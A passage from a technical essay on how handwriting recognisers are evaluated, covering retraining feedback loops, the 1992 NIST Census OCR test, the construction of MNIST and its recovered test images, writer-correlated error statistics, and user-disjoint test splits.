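| After one retraining | 2.5 mm | 4.5 mm | 4.5% | 18.8% |
| After two | 2.75 mm | 4.75 mm | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| In the long run | 3 mm | 5 mm | 2.3% | 26.1% |

New users still write as in $D(0)$, leaving an average of 3 mm between letters, so the final version misreads half of their c–l pairs. A company that tests only on its existing customers would see steady improvement.

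The error rate for new users can also stay the same. If practised users adopt a shape that new users never write, such as the curly L, retraining may help the system read that shape without changing how it reads ordinary Ls.

The threshold in the example converges because each retraining moves it half as far as the one before. The update is $t_{k+1} = (1 + t_k + 2)/2$, which stops changing at $t = 3$. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for such convergence. They call the data's response $\varepsilon$-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by the average distance the data points have to travel. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data. Each round then multiplies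 the distance to the end point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

In the example, raising the threshold by 1 mm moves half of all gaps by 1 mm, so $\varepsilon = 1/2$. The midpoint also minimises the average of $\frac{1}{2}(t-x)^2$ over all gaps $x$, a loss for which $\gamma = \beta = 1$. The theorem therefore gives a factor of one half, the same as the rate in the example.

Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, since the data contain nothing that contradicts the model. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, even for practised users. With a threshold of 5 mm, they would learn to leave 7 mm between letters and their error would fall to 1.1%, while new users' error would be 48.9%. Palm made a milder choice of this kind when it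 picked a recogniser that did well on $D(f)$ and accepted a higher error at the start, but most people could learn its alphabet in minutes.

Perdomo's condition requires the model's influence on the data to be fairly weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers stronger influence, in cases where an outcome depends partly on a fixed signal $s$ and partly on the model's own prediction. For example, the time people spend watching a video may depend on its quality and on how prominently a platform displays it after predicting that people will watch. If $b$ is the strength of the feedback and the developer adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, each retraining gives

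$$f_{k+1} = \frac{a s + b f_k}{1+\delta}.$$

With $b = 2$ and no penalty, the distance from the fixed point doubles each time. With a penalty of $\delta = 3$, it halves each time, and the predictions converge to a multiple of $s$. A large enough penalty makes the predictions converge however strong the feedback is.

The result doesn't carry over directly to handwriting. The letter someone means to write is like the fixed signal in that the recogniser doesn't alter it, but the recogniser does alter the shapes people use for that letter, and Hardt's formula doesn't describe this kind of feedback. Convergence wouldn't protect new users anyway, since the threshold example also converges.

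The basic theory also leaves out the time that users take to adapt. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe its map from models to data as stateless, meaning that the same model always produces the same distribution. At any moment, though, some of a product's users are in their first ten minutes while others have years of practice. If new users produce a share $s$ of all the text, the overall error rate is

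$$(1-s)\,\text{Risk}(f,D(f)) + s\,\text{Risk}(f,D(0)).$$

In the example, the final version has a lower overall error rate than the original when $s$ is below about 40%. Retraining could therefore be reasonable for the company's customers as a whole. But it would make the product harder to start using, and some people who had a 26% error rate on their first day would presumably never become practised users.

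### Whether practice should count

If five minutes of practice gives people 97% accuracy that mostly lasts for a week, that is a real merit of Graffiti. Hawkins never claimed that it would work without instruction, and nobody judges a keyboard by how fast people type on their first day. It may therefore seem unfair to count the users' learning against the recogniser.

This is a good reason to report practised accuracy, but first-use accuracy is still needed. MacKenzie and Zhang give both figures and say how much practice separated them, so a reader can judge whether the improvement is worth the effort. If Santos and colleagues had published only the 96.8%, a buyer would have had no warning that a novice might get 57%. The neat writers in Gates's account knew only the practised accuracy of their own program. Both measures are also useful for a wristband that people learn to control or a speech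 recogniser that they learn to speak to.

Whether first-use accuracy or accuracy after practice matters more depends on how much someone will write. Suppose 20 minutes of learning reduces the error rate from 8% to 3%, and correcting a character takes three seconds. The user saves the 20 minutes spent learning after avoiding 400 errors, which takes 8,000 characters, or about 1,600 words. The owner of a pocket organiser might write that much in a few weeks. Someone who fills in a single paper form never sees the recogniser's output and has no chance to practise, so only first-use accuracy matters.

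## The 1992 US Census test: training on Census workers, testing on students

Almost everyone who answers a census is a new user. The US Census Bureau had heard for nearly three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. After the 1990 census, it paid the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, to find out how well they could. This led to an open test and a meeting in May 1992, which Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) describe in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*.

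The test covered one step in reading a form. A program received the image of a single character, cut out from its surroundings, and had to identify it. Twenty-nine organisations from North America and Europe agreed to take part, and 26 of them returned results from more than 45 systems. NIST first sent them a disc with over 300,000 labelled characters, which they could use for training. It then sent a second disc with about 85,000 unlabelled characters, about 59,000 of them digits. The organisations ran the tests without supervision from NIST and had two weeks to return their answers.

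The characters on both discs came from a one-page form with boxes for up to 130 digits, the alphabet in capitals and the alphabet in small letters. The training disc (the Census workers' set) held characters written by 2,100 Census field workers. The test disc (the students' set) held characters written by 500 high school students during a maths or science class. For a system trained on the workers' set, the split was therefore user-disjoint, but the students also came from a different population, so the system's error rate on them combined the effects of new users and a new population.

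### From 1.56% to 20.7%

Error rates on digits ranged from 1.56% to 20.7%, and about half the systems were below 5%. The system with the highest rate had a listed training set of only 800 digits. Letters were harder, with error rates from 3.7% to 34% for capitals and from 13% to 48% for small letters.

OCR Systems, a Pennsylvania company, had the lowest error rate on digits. Its rate was half the next best, which was 3.16%, and nearly the same as the 1.57% of a person who read the first 10,000 test digits. But the company had trained on a very large private database, so its result doesn't show what a recogniser could learn from the Census workers' handwriting. AEG, a German company that trained on the workers' set, had an error rate of 3.4%.

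The human error rate of 1.57% came from one reader, Jon Geist, the chairman of the organising committee, who worked at about one digit per second. *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues, 1994) reports that he marked 1.22% of the digits as unreadable and misread only 0.35% of the rest. The 1.57% therefore counts every digit he declined to read as an error, while the machine had to guess. A technician later read all the test digits more slowly and took a second look at the ones he had first rejected. He rejected 0.56% and misread 0.45% of the rest, or about 1.0% in total if every rejection counts as an error. A careful person was therefore better than the best machine, though Geist and colleagues considered the advantage too small to matter economically.

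A census office would want the machine to pass doubtful characters to a person, but OCR Systems' program identified its doubtful answers poorly. After it set aside the 10% of digits it rated least certain, its error rate on the rest was still 1.50%. The same step reduced the error rate of AEG's program from 3.4% to 0.7%.

The pooled error rates also don't show the differences between students. Wilson (1992), in *Effectiveness of Feature and Classifier Algorithms in Character Recognition Systems*, compared 11 of the systems, with digit error rates between 3.7% and 5.1%. None of them read every digit correctly for more than 80 of the 500 students. Each student contributed about 117 digits, so if a 3.7% error rate fell evenly on everyone, only about six students would have had no errors. If the best system came anywhere near 80, its errors must have been concentrated on some of the students.

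### The same mistakes from different programs

Most participants had training errors below 0.5%, and most of them said the students' characters seemed different from the workers' and harder to read. Everyone who had trained on the workers' set thought a better training set would have lowered their error rate.

The systems used very different methods, from neural networks to comparison with stored templates, but Wilson found that their answers were highly correlated. This is probably because some digits are hard for any program, and because programs trained on the same people's digits have no examples of the shapes those people don't write.

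The conference report's figures show both effects. For each pair of systems, Wilkinson and colleagues give the share of digits on which the two agreed and the share on which both were right. The difference is the share on which they made the same mistake. For AEG and the better of Kodak's two systems, which also trained almost entirely on the workers' set, this was 96.05 − 94.48, or about 1.6% of all digits. For AEG and Recognition Equipment, a Texas company that used none of NIST's data, it was 94.66 − 93.89, or about 0.8%. Kodak and Recognition Equipment had nearly the same error rate, 4.1% and 4.0%.

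If errors were independent, AEG and either of the other two would both be wrong on only about 0.14% of digits. The actual figure was 0.8%, presumably because some of the students' digits were hard for all three systems. The further rise to 1.6% for the two systems that shared a training set suggests that sharing it led to more errors in common, but doesn't prove it, since the three companies' methods also differed.

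### Swapping the training and test groups

One participant proposed a more direct check, which Patrick Grother of NIST carried out after the meeting. He used the same program throughout, so that differences in the results would come from the data.

The program reduced each image from 1,024 pixels to 48 numbers that captured most of the variation between images. It then compared the new digit $x$ with every stored training digit $x_i$, and each of these voted for its own label $y_i$. The vote was stronger the closer the two digits were, so the score for label $k$ was

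$$s_k(x) = \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly a vote fades with distance. The program chose the label with the highest score. With this method a rare shape still counts, because even a few stored crossed sevens will outvote everything else when a similar shape turns up. The neural networks of the time tended to learn such shapes poorly, as Apple's engineers found with the three-stroke 5.

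Grother took 500 people from each group and divided them into ten blocks of 50. To measure the error within a group, he trained the program on nine blocks (450 people) and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every block had served as the test. To measure the error across groups, he also trained it on 450 people from one group, but tested it on all ten blocks of the other.

| Digits | Tested on workers | Tested on students |
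|---|---|---|
| Trained on workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The original table labels these figures "Correct %", but its caption and the surrounding text show that they are error rates. Each figure is an average over ten blocks, whose error rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 3.5% and 3.8%, but the difference between 1.7% and 6.8% is far too large for that.

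After training on workers, the program made four times as many errors on students as on other workers. After training on students, it did about equally well on both groups. Grother concluded that the students' digits covered a broader range, including shapes close to most of the workers' digits and others that were rare among the workers. Crossed sevens, a European habit, were far more common among the students, whom he describes as more diverse and cosmopolitan. The total pixel variance of the students' images was also about 11% higher.

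The workers' error rate roughly doubled, from 1.7% to 3.5%, when the program trained on students instead of workers. The program read each group's digits best when it had trained on other members of that group. The student-trained program did equally well on both groups only because the workers' digits were easier to read, which roughly made up for the unfamiliar training data.

The worker-trained program's gap of 5.1 points can be divided in a similar way. When each group had a program trained on its own members' writing, the students' error rate was 2.1 points higher than the workers'. Training on workers instead of students added the other 3.0 points, raising the students' error rate from 3.8% to 6.8%.

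A developer choosing between the two training sets would need to know who was going to use the recogniser. If a share $p$ of users write like the students and the rest like the workers, the expected error in percent is $1.7 + 5.1p$ after training on workers and $3.5 + 0.3p$ after training on students. The two are equal at $p = 0.375$, so the students' set is better if more than about three in eight users write like students. It is also safer if the developer doesn't know $p$, because the expected error is at most 3.8% for any mixture of the two groups.

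Part of the difference may come from Grother's program. For the workers' digits, 43 numbers were enough to capture 75% of the variation between images, but the students' digits needed 70. The program used 48 for both, so it lost more information about the students' digits. Grother acknowledged that using more might have brought the two within-group error rates closer.

### Letters

He ran the same tests on letters, using 96 numbers for each image and slightly fewer workers.

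| | Capitals, workers | Capitals, students | Small letters, workers | Small letters, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on workers | 14.2% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 23.5% |
| Trained on students | 19.3% | 16.5% | 25.9% | 19.2% |

With letters, the program did worse on whichever group it had not trained on. For capitals, the two cross-group error rates are almost identical. For small letters, the program did no worse when trained and tested on students than when trained and tested on workers, and it made more errors on workers after training on students than on students after training on workers. The workers' letters also had higher pixel variance than the students' letters, the opposite of the result for digits.

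The two groups' letters therefore seem to differ without one collection being much more varied than the other. Each contains shapes that are rare in the other, so a developer who used only one would miss some of what the other group writes. Choosing the more varied group recovered much of the loss for digits, but doing the same for letters would take samples from both groups.

The error rates for letters are much higher partly because the program had fewer examples to learn from. Each person wrote each capital and lowercase letter only once, which gave the program about 400 examples of each, compared with roughly 5,000 of each digit. NIST had also warned participants that up to 30% of the lowercase letters in the training files were actually small capitals, because people had printed capitals when the form asked for lowercase.

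### Adding crossed sevens

Kodak was one of two companies that tried to improve their training data. It trained one system on 180,000 digits from the workers' set, and that system's error rate on the students was 4.7%. After looking at the results, Kodak added 2,310 crossed sevens from its own collection, changed nothing else, and trained a second system, which had an error rate of 4.1%. The new digits made up only 1.3% of the training data, but they prevented about 390 errors. If all of these were misread sevens, the change corrected the reading of about one in fifteen of the sevens in the test.

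But Kodak had to know that the shape was missing, and it learned this from its results on the students. A company that trained on Census workers and sold its recogniser directly to the public would have had no such warning. For the same reason, 4.1% is a slightly optimistic estimate of the error rate on a third population, whose members might write fours or nines in unusual ways instead.

After the conference, AEG reran the digit test with a system trained on the company's internal database instead of the original training data, and the error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.9%. Wilkinson and colleagues don't say how large this database was or who wrote the digits, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from more variety, more samples or a closer match to the students' handwriting.

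Both changes removed only about one error in seven. In Grother's tests, training on students instead of workers removed 44% of the errors on students, which suggests that samples from students would have helped more than either company's change. The comparison is loose, because his program started from a higher error rate and trained on fewer people.

Recognition Equipment had 245,000 digits of its own but did slightly worse than AEG did with the workers' set, so private data didn't guarantee a good result either. Methods also affected accuracy. After the conference, NIST cut the error rate of one of its systems from 7.7% to 5.0%, mostly by improving how it processed and compared the images, though it also used a larger training set.

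### Who returned the form, and which characters survived

Census workers and high school students seem to write digits differently, but NIST also obtained the two sets of digits in different ways.

The form went to 3,400 permanent field workers, and only 2,100 returned it. Wilkinson and colleagues assume that these were the more motivated workers, who may also have written more neatly. The students had to complete the form in class, and some presumably didn't care much about it. The report suggests that their attitude was probably closer to that of the public filling in a census form. This would make the students' set the more realistic one, but it would also mean that the gap was partly due to how carefully people wrote and not to the shapes they had learned.

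Segmentation introduced a second selection effect, because NIST separated the workers' characters with an older version of its program than it used for the students'. The older version often failed when characters touched or overlapped, so the workers' set lacks the characters it failed on. Out of a possible 65,000 digits on 500 forms, NIST obtained 53,449 for the workers and 58,646 for the students. Digits that touch their neighbours may well be harder to read in other ways, because people who write in a hurry both run digits together and distort them.

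Either selection could be large enough to explain why students' digits seemed harder than workers'. When the recognition program was trained and tested on the same group, its error rate was 3.8% for students and 1.7% for workers. Suppose the newer program would have found as many digits on the workers' forms as on the students', about 5,200 more than the earlier program found. If the recognition program had misread about a quarter of these extra digits, the workers' error rate would have risen to 3.8%. A quarter is a high error rate, but not an absurd one for digits that the earlier program couldn't separate. Similarly, if the 1,300 workers who didn't return the form would have had an average error rate of about 7%, including them would have raised the workers' average to the students'. If both selections were at work, neither would have needed to be as extreme.

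The missing digits could also help explain the other 3.0 points. A program trained on neatly separated digits has less chance to learn what digits look like when cut away from their neighbours, and the students' set probably had more of these cut digits.

Grother therefore wrote that the explanation based on different groups of writers "has not been proven". He thought the letter results weakened it, because a general difference between the groups should have made the students' letters harder to recognize too.

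But the same argument counts against the two selections. The same workers returned the form for letters as for digits, and the older program lost a similar share of their letters. It isolated no capitals at all for 20 of the first 500 workers. If motivation or the loss of touching characters had made the workers' digits easy, their small letters should have been easier too. This objection doesn't apply to a habit such as crossing sevens, which affects only digits. Kodak's test shows that this habit accounted for some of the errors, but the gain of 0.7 points leaves most of the gap unexplained. The letter tests may also have been too crude to reveal a difference in difficulty, because they had so few examples and such high error rates.

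### An experiment to separate the causes

The easiest step would have been to do what Grother proposed: run the newer program on the workers' original forms, check the labels again and repeat the cross-validation. If the workers' digits had then been as hard to recognize as the students', the older program would have been the cause of the gap. If the gap had stayed the same, the cause would have to be the writers or the care they took.

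Separating the effect of care from the effect of population would have required new samples. NIST could have asked workers and students to fill in the form during working hours or class, so that nobody could opt out. It could have told a random half of each group to print as neatly as possible and the other half to write as they would on any other form. If one program had then isolated all the characters, the difference between the two halves of a group would have shown the effect of care, and the difference between workers and students with the same instructions would have shown the effect of population.

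This wouldn't have needed many more people than NIST already had. Error rates for blocks of 50 people had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 percentage points, so an average over 250 people would have a standard error of roughly 0.2 points. Four groups of 250 would have been enough to detect a difference of one point, as long as error rates didn't vary much more among the less careful writers than they had among the students.

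If carelessness caused the errors, the Census Bureau might have reduced them by redesigning the form or its instructions. But if people had learned to write characters differently, it would have needed training samples from a wider range of people.

### What the participants asked for

At the meeting, some participants asked NIST to run two tests in future, one with training and test data from the same source and one with training and test data from different sources, because real applications could be of either kind. Others wanted to know which part of the country or the world the writers came from, so they could allow for what they called handwriting dialects. Another request was to split the students' set into training and test parts. Researchers later mixed the Census workers' and students' samples to make the MNIST dataset.

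For the second conference, held in February 1994, the participants overwhelmingly wanted many more writers and training data that were more like the test data. NIST used answers about industry and occupation from real 1990 census forms. The training images came from odd-numbered rolls of microfilm and the test images from even-numbered rolls, an assignment chosen by a coin toss, so both came from the same population of respondents. The task was much harder, because the systems had to read whole phrases. On images scanned from paper, the best system that met the deadline got 39.7% of the answers wrong, according to Geist and colleagues, compared with 8.5% for the clerks who had typed them in during the census.

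These figures can't show how much the better match between training and test data helped, because the task also changed. In *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996) found no correlation, among organisations that took part in both conferences, between error rates on single characters in the first and on whole answers in the second. A buyer would therefore have learned little from a system's score on the students' characters about how well it would read a census form. Both conference reports advised buyers to test any system on data from their own application.

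## MNIST: mixing the two groups and counting writers instead of images

After the Census test, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges rearranged its digits into a new dataset, MNIST, which has been a standard test of learning methods ever since. LeCun explains in *MNIST handwritten digit database* that they did this because the Census workers' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise than the students', and learning experiments support sensible conclusions only if the result doesn't depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing.

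Yadav and Bottou (2019) quote the original description of how MNIST was built in *Cold Case*. LeCun and his colleagues put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, nearly 30,000 images in each. They then filled both sets up to 60,000 with Census workers' digits, taking training images from the start of the workers' set and test images from image 35,000 onwards. The workers' images were stored writer by writer, and about 4,000 unused images separated the two stretches, so no worker appeared in both sets. They shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred it in a 28 by 28 pixel image. They released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test images, possibly because the computers of the time were slow, and the other 50,000 were lost.

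Mixing the two groups made the comparison of learning methods fairer. In the Census test, methods learned from workers' handwriting and were tested on students', so one could score higher because it better handled crossed sevens and other shapes missing from its training data. Another method might have won if the groups had been swapped. In MNIST, the training and test sets contain the same mixture, so a method that scores higher has probably learned more from its training samples.

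But MNIST no longer tests a recogniser on a population absent from its training data. No writer appears in both the training and test sets, so the error rate applies to new writers, but only those from an even mixture of Census workers and Maryland high school students. An MNIST error rate of 1% could mean 1% for each group, or 0.2% for workers and 1.8% for students, and it doesn't measure the error rate for any other group.

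The way the images were centred also matters. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. A recogniser trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the official test. A company that prepared its customers' digits with different software could therefore see more errors even if the customers wrote exactly like the people in MNIST.

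### The 50,000 recovered images

Nobody had recorded exactly how the original images were turned into MNIST images, so Yadav and Bottou worked it out by trial and error. They processed the NIST originals as the old description suggested, compared the results with MNIST, and corrected their program until nearly every digit matched. They could then identify who had written each digit and rebuild the 50,000 lost test images, which no researcher could have used to tune a recogniser while they were missing.

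They then ran a range of recognisers on both parts of the test set. All ten models with reported figures made more errors on the recovered images. The table shows five of these models.

| Recogniser | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among the most similar training digits | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s | 0.82% | 1.08% |
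| ResNet-18, a modern neural network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Three modern networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Yadav and Bottou attribute the difference to overuse of the official test. Hundreds of publications had reported results on the same 10,000 images. If researchers keep whichever design scores best, some of those designs will suit those images by luck. The damage was much smaller than many had feared, because the models ranked in almost the same order on the official test as on the recovered images. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set.

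They explain the stable ranking by the fact that all recognisers read the same images. In one of their examples, recogniser A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and recogniser B misreads 170. Most of these are the same digits, with 40 misread only by A and 10 only by B. The difference of 30 is well above the roughly $1.7\sqrt{40+10} = 12$ needed for 95% confidence that B is better, and would still be convincing as one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments on the same test, A's error rate of 2% has a margin of half a percentage point, too wide to distinguish it from B's 1.7%. MNIST is therefore much more reliable for ranking two recognisers than for measuring how often either one fails.

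### Forty-eight Census workers

The official test may also have been easier from the start because of who wrote its digits. Of its 10,000 images, 5,001 come from the 250 students and 4,999 from only 48 Census workers.

The recovered images contain the two groups in nearly the same proportions, about 24,600 from students and 25,400 from workers, so the balance between the groups can't explain the gap. The students are also the same 250 people, and only the workers differ. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2026) counts 535 writers in the full test set, so roughly 240 workers appear only in the recovered part.

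Yadav and Bottou noticed the small number of workers but weren't very worried by it, since the workers' clean images add little to the total error. The 48 may still have written more cleanly than most of their colleagues. If the students' images are equally hard in both parts, an error rate about half a percentage point higher for the other workers than for the 48, say 0.7% against 0.2%, would account for LeNet-5's whole gap. Whether chance could produce such a difference depends on how much information 4,999 images from 48 people contain.

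Suppose $k$ writers each supply $m$ images, $n = km$ in total, and a recogniser misreads each image with probability $p$. An error on one of a writer's digits makes an error on another of that writer's digits more likely, with correlation $\rho$. Errors on different writers' digits are independent. The variance of a single outcome is $p(1-p)$, and each writer contributes $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of images with covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the measured error rate is therefore

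$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p) + k\,m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)\Big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent images it would be $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of images if $\rho = 0$ and the number of writers if $\rho = 1$, since a recogniser then reads either all of a person's digits correctly or none of them. The workers supplied about 104 images each and the students about 20, so the same correlation reduces the effective sample size far more in the workers' half of the test.

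| Assumed $\rho$ | Workers' 4,999 images count as | Students' 5,001 images count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,999 | 5,001 |
| 0.01 | 2,460 | 4,200 |
| 0.05 | 810 | 2,560 |
| 0.2 | 230 | 1,040 |

More images from the same 48 workers would hardly help. With $\rho = 0.05$, the effective size cannot exceed $48/0.05 = 960$, however many digits each worker writes.

At an average error of 1%, a correlation of 0.05 means that writers' individual error rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Many writers would then have almost no errors, and a few would have error rates of 5% or more. Patrick Grother's experiments with the Census data allow a rough check on the 0.05. His program had an error rate of 1.7% when trained and tested on workers. If its errors had been independent, the error rates for blocks of 50 workers would have had a standard deviation of about 0.18 points. The actual standard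 deviation was 0.3 to 0.5 points, which implies a $\rho$ between about 0.02 and 0.07 for workers. The same calculation for students gives 0.03 or less, so 0.05 may be too high for them. A modern network could also have a different $\rho$ from Grother's program.

If a recogniser has a 1% error rate in both groups and $\rho = 0.05$, the official test is only as precise as a test on about 2,500 independent images. The margin of error is then ±0.4 points, rather than the usual ±0.2 that Yadav and Bottou calculate as if all images were independent.

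The same correction weakens the evidence for overuse. LeNet-5's gap is 0.26 points. With independent images and a true error rate of 1%, this would be 2.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large in either direction less than 2% of the time. However, images by the same writer are not independent. The same students appear in both parts, so differences between students mostly cancel out, but differences between workers don't. If $\rho$ is 0.05 and the true error rates are 0.6% for workers and 1.4% for students, the gap is only 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about 13% of the time. With $\rho = 0.02$, it is 1.9 standard errors.

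All ten models did worse on the recovered images, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all were tested on digits from the same 48 workers. If those workers were unusually neat, every model would have benefited. Overuse also doesn't explain the result of the simplest method in the table well. That method has little to tune besides how many similar digits it counts in the vote, yet it lost 0.24 points, almost as much as LeNet-5. Overuse and a group of workers with easy-to-read digits may both have contributed to the drop.

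The writer labels allow a better test. The students' official images seem to be a random sample of everything those students wrote for the test set. If a model does worse on the students' recovered images than on their official ones, differences between people can't be the reason, and overuse is the more likely explanation. If the gap appears only among the workers, it probably comes from the choice of the 48.

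### The number of users in an error bound

The number of writers matters in training as well as in testing. The variance above can also be written as

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{\rho}{k} + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right],$$

where the part with $\rho/k$ shrinks only if the number of writers grows. In learning theory, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, proved a bound with a similar structure. Like Kairouz and colleagues, they draw users first and then samples from each user. Let $N$ be the number of users and $n$ now the number of samples from each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between the average loss on the training samples and the expected loss on new users is at most

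$$a\left(\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\alpha/2} + \frac{b + c\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

for every recogniser in the class under study. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the loss and on how complicated the recognisers may be, and $\alpha$ is 1 in the usual case. However many samples each user gives, the part with $\sqrt{N}$ remains, and halving it takes four times as many users.

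The part with $n$ arises because Blanchard and his colleagues let the recogniser use a new user's other samples, without labels, before it classifies any one of them, much as the rest of the page could help with a flagged 1. With more samples, the recogniser can better estimate the user's style. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of this work, showed that their method approaches the best achievable error as $N$ grows, even if the number of samples per user stays limited. With few samples per user, however, the best achievable error may itself be higher, because they reveal less about each user.

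They also considered how many samples a developer could discard to save computing time. If each user supplies far more samples than there are users, keeping only about $N$ samples from each should do little harm in the usual case. MNIST has far too few images per writer for this to apply, with about 111 from each of 539 training writers. These upper bounds can be far above the actual error, so they are more useful for deciding what data to collect than for predicting an error rate.

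How much the unlabelled samples help depends on how much information they carry about the correct labels. In an artificial test, each simulated user's points lay on a tilted ellipse, and the tilt determined the correct labels. A single rule for everybody did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of users or samples. The method that took each user's points into account did much better, and it improved as the numbers of users and samples grew. On real blood samples, where the program had to pick out one type of cell, the method barely helped. In the 2011 experiment, which trained on ten people and tested on 25, the error rate was 2.29% with the method and 2.32% without it.

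All these results concern average performance over users. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) instead ask how many users the developer must sample to find a recogniser whose error is below a threshold $\tau$ for all but a small share $\gamma$ of new users.

If a finished recogniser has an error above $\tau$ for more than 5% of users, the chance that its error is below $\tau$ for all of 59 randomly chosen test users is less than $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. So 59 good results would be fairly strong evidence that at most 5% of users have an error above $\tau$. Training needs more than 59 people, because the developer picks the recogniser to suit the people in the sample.

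The number of additional users needed depends on how many ways the available recognisers can do well on some users and badly on others. Dwork and colleagues look for the largest set of users such that, for every way of dividing the set in two, some recogniser has an error clearly below $\tau$ for everyone on one side and above $\tau$ for everyone on the other. The size of this set determines the number of users needed, up to logarithmic factors. The set can be small even when the recognisers are complicated, for instance if the users are all alike. Their training method minimises the highest error for any user in the sample instead of the average error.

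The guarantee assumes that some single recogniser works tolerably for everyone, which isn't true of the plain and flagged writers in the earlier example.

### The same people on both sides

MNIST's creators made sure that no writer appeared in both the training and test sets, but researchers who merge the two sets and shuffle the images before splitting them again would lose this protection. In the digit experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a test on writers already seen in training would have missed nearly two thirds of the errors that occur with new writers.

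The phone-sensor experiment by Saeb and colleagues did not show whether the shuffled or the user-disjoint test was closer to the truth, so they simulated patients to find out. Each measurement combined the effect of a disease, a fixed peculiarity of the person, variation between that person's records, and general noise. They trained a program on half the data and tested it on the other half, once with the records shuffled and once with no person in both halves. They then ran each program on ten new simulated people.

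Splitting the data by person gave an error close to that on the ten new people, while the shuffled split gave an error far too low. When the data came from only a few people, making their peculiarities stronger hardly changed the shuffled error, because the program had already seen nearly everyone, but it sharply increased the error on people the program had not seen. The gap between the two errors shrank as the number of people grew, since individuals were then harder to identify, but it remained with 32 people.

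Published results follow the same pattern. In a review of clinical studies, the median error was 5.6% among studies that split their data by record and 13.0% among those that split it by person, although the studies also differed in their tasks. Both kinds had about the same number of citations, so readers apparently didn't discount the studies that split by record. The 2026 study of script classification found the same kind of gap between known and unknown manuscripts.

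### Whole numbers by one writer

The best published accuracy on MNIST is 99.87%, or 13 errors in 10,000 digits, but few people need to read single digits written by strangers. Wagstaff used the recovered writer labels to build a test of whole numbers. For each of 10,000 items, her program chose a valid US ZIP code and a random test writer, then assembled the code from images of that writer's digits. The best of her recognisers, a seven-layer neural network trained on MNIST, misread 0.83% of the digits in the official test and 2.99% of the ZIP codes.

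If errors were independent and equally common in both tests, a recogniser that misread 0.83% of single digits would misread $1-(1-0.0083)^5$, or 4.1%, of five-digit ZIP codes. All of Wagstaff's recognisers did better than this calculation predicts. She suggests that ZIP codes contain different digits from the MNIST test, and that some digits are harder than others.

Differences between writers could also explain it. When errors are concentrated among a few writers, fewer ZIP codes are wrong, because a code with two misread digits counts as only one wrong code. With $\rho = 0.05$ and a beta distribution, a standard model of how error rates vary between people, the expected share of wrong codes falls from 4.1% to 3.7%.

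The mix of people changed too. The roughly 1,250 writers Wagstaff added to MNIST's 535 test writers were all Census workers, because MNIST had already used every student. Students wrote half of the official test images but only about 14% of the ZIP codes. If the network misread 1.1% of students' digits and 0.5% of workers', this change alone would account for the result. The error rate for students would be about twice the rate for workers, roughly as in Grother's tests within each group. The real difference may be smaller, because the other explanations probably also contribute.

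The consequences of an error depend on the application. Only 37,988 of the 100,000 possible ZIP codes are in use, so about half of the network's wrong answers weren't valid codes, and a mail sorter could pass those items to a person. The other half, 1.51% of all items, would send the letter to the wrong place. The same network had the lowest error rate on cheque amounts, but a five-layer network's errors, though more frequent, were less costly.

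Wagstaff also compared error rates between regions. The seven-layer network misread no codes in one part of Vermont and 8% in part of Los Angeles. The regions averaged about 100 items each, so chance explains some of the spread. Any real difference comes from the digits in the codes, not from how people in those places write, because the program assigned writers to codes at random.

The main opportunity in the new test is to use one digit to help read another. Wagstaff shows a number whose last digit could be a 5 or a 9. The same person wrote a clear 9 earlier in the number, and it looks different, so the last digit is more likely to be a 5. None of her recognisers used such clues, because each read every digit separately.

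The test skips the step of separating the digits, and it joins digits written in different places on a form. All the writers are still Census workers and Maryland high school students from around 1990, and Wagstaff warns that they may not be varied enough to show how well a recogniser would read numbers written by the general public.

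## Speech recognisers and speakers missing from the training data

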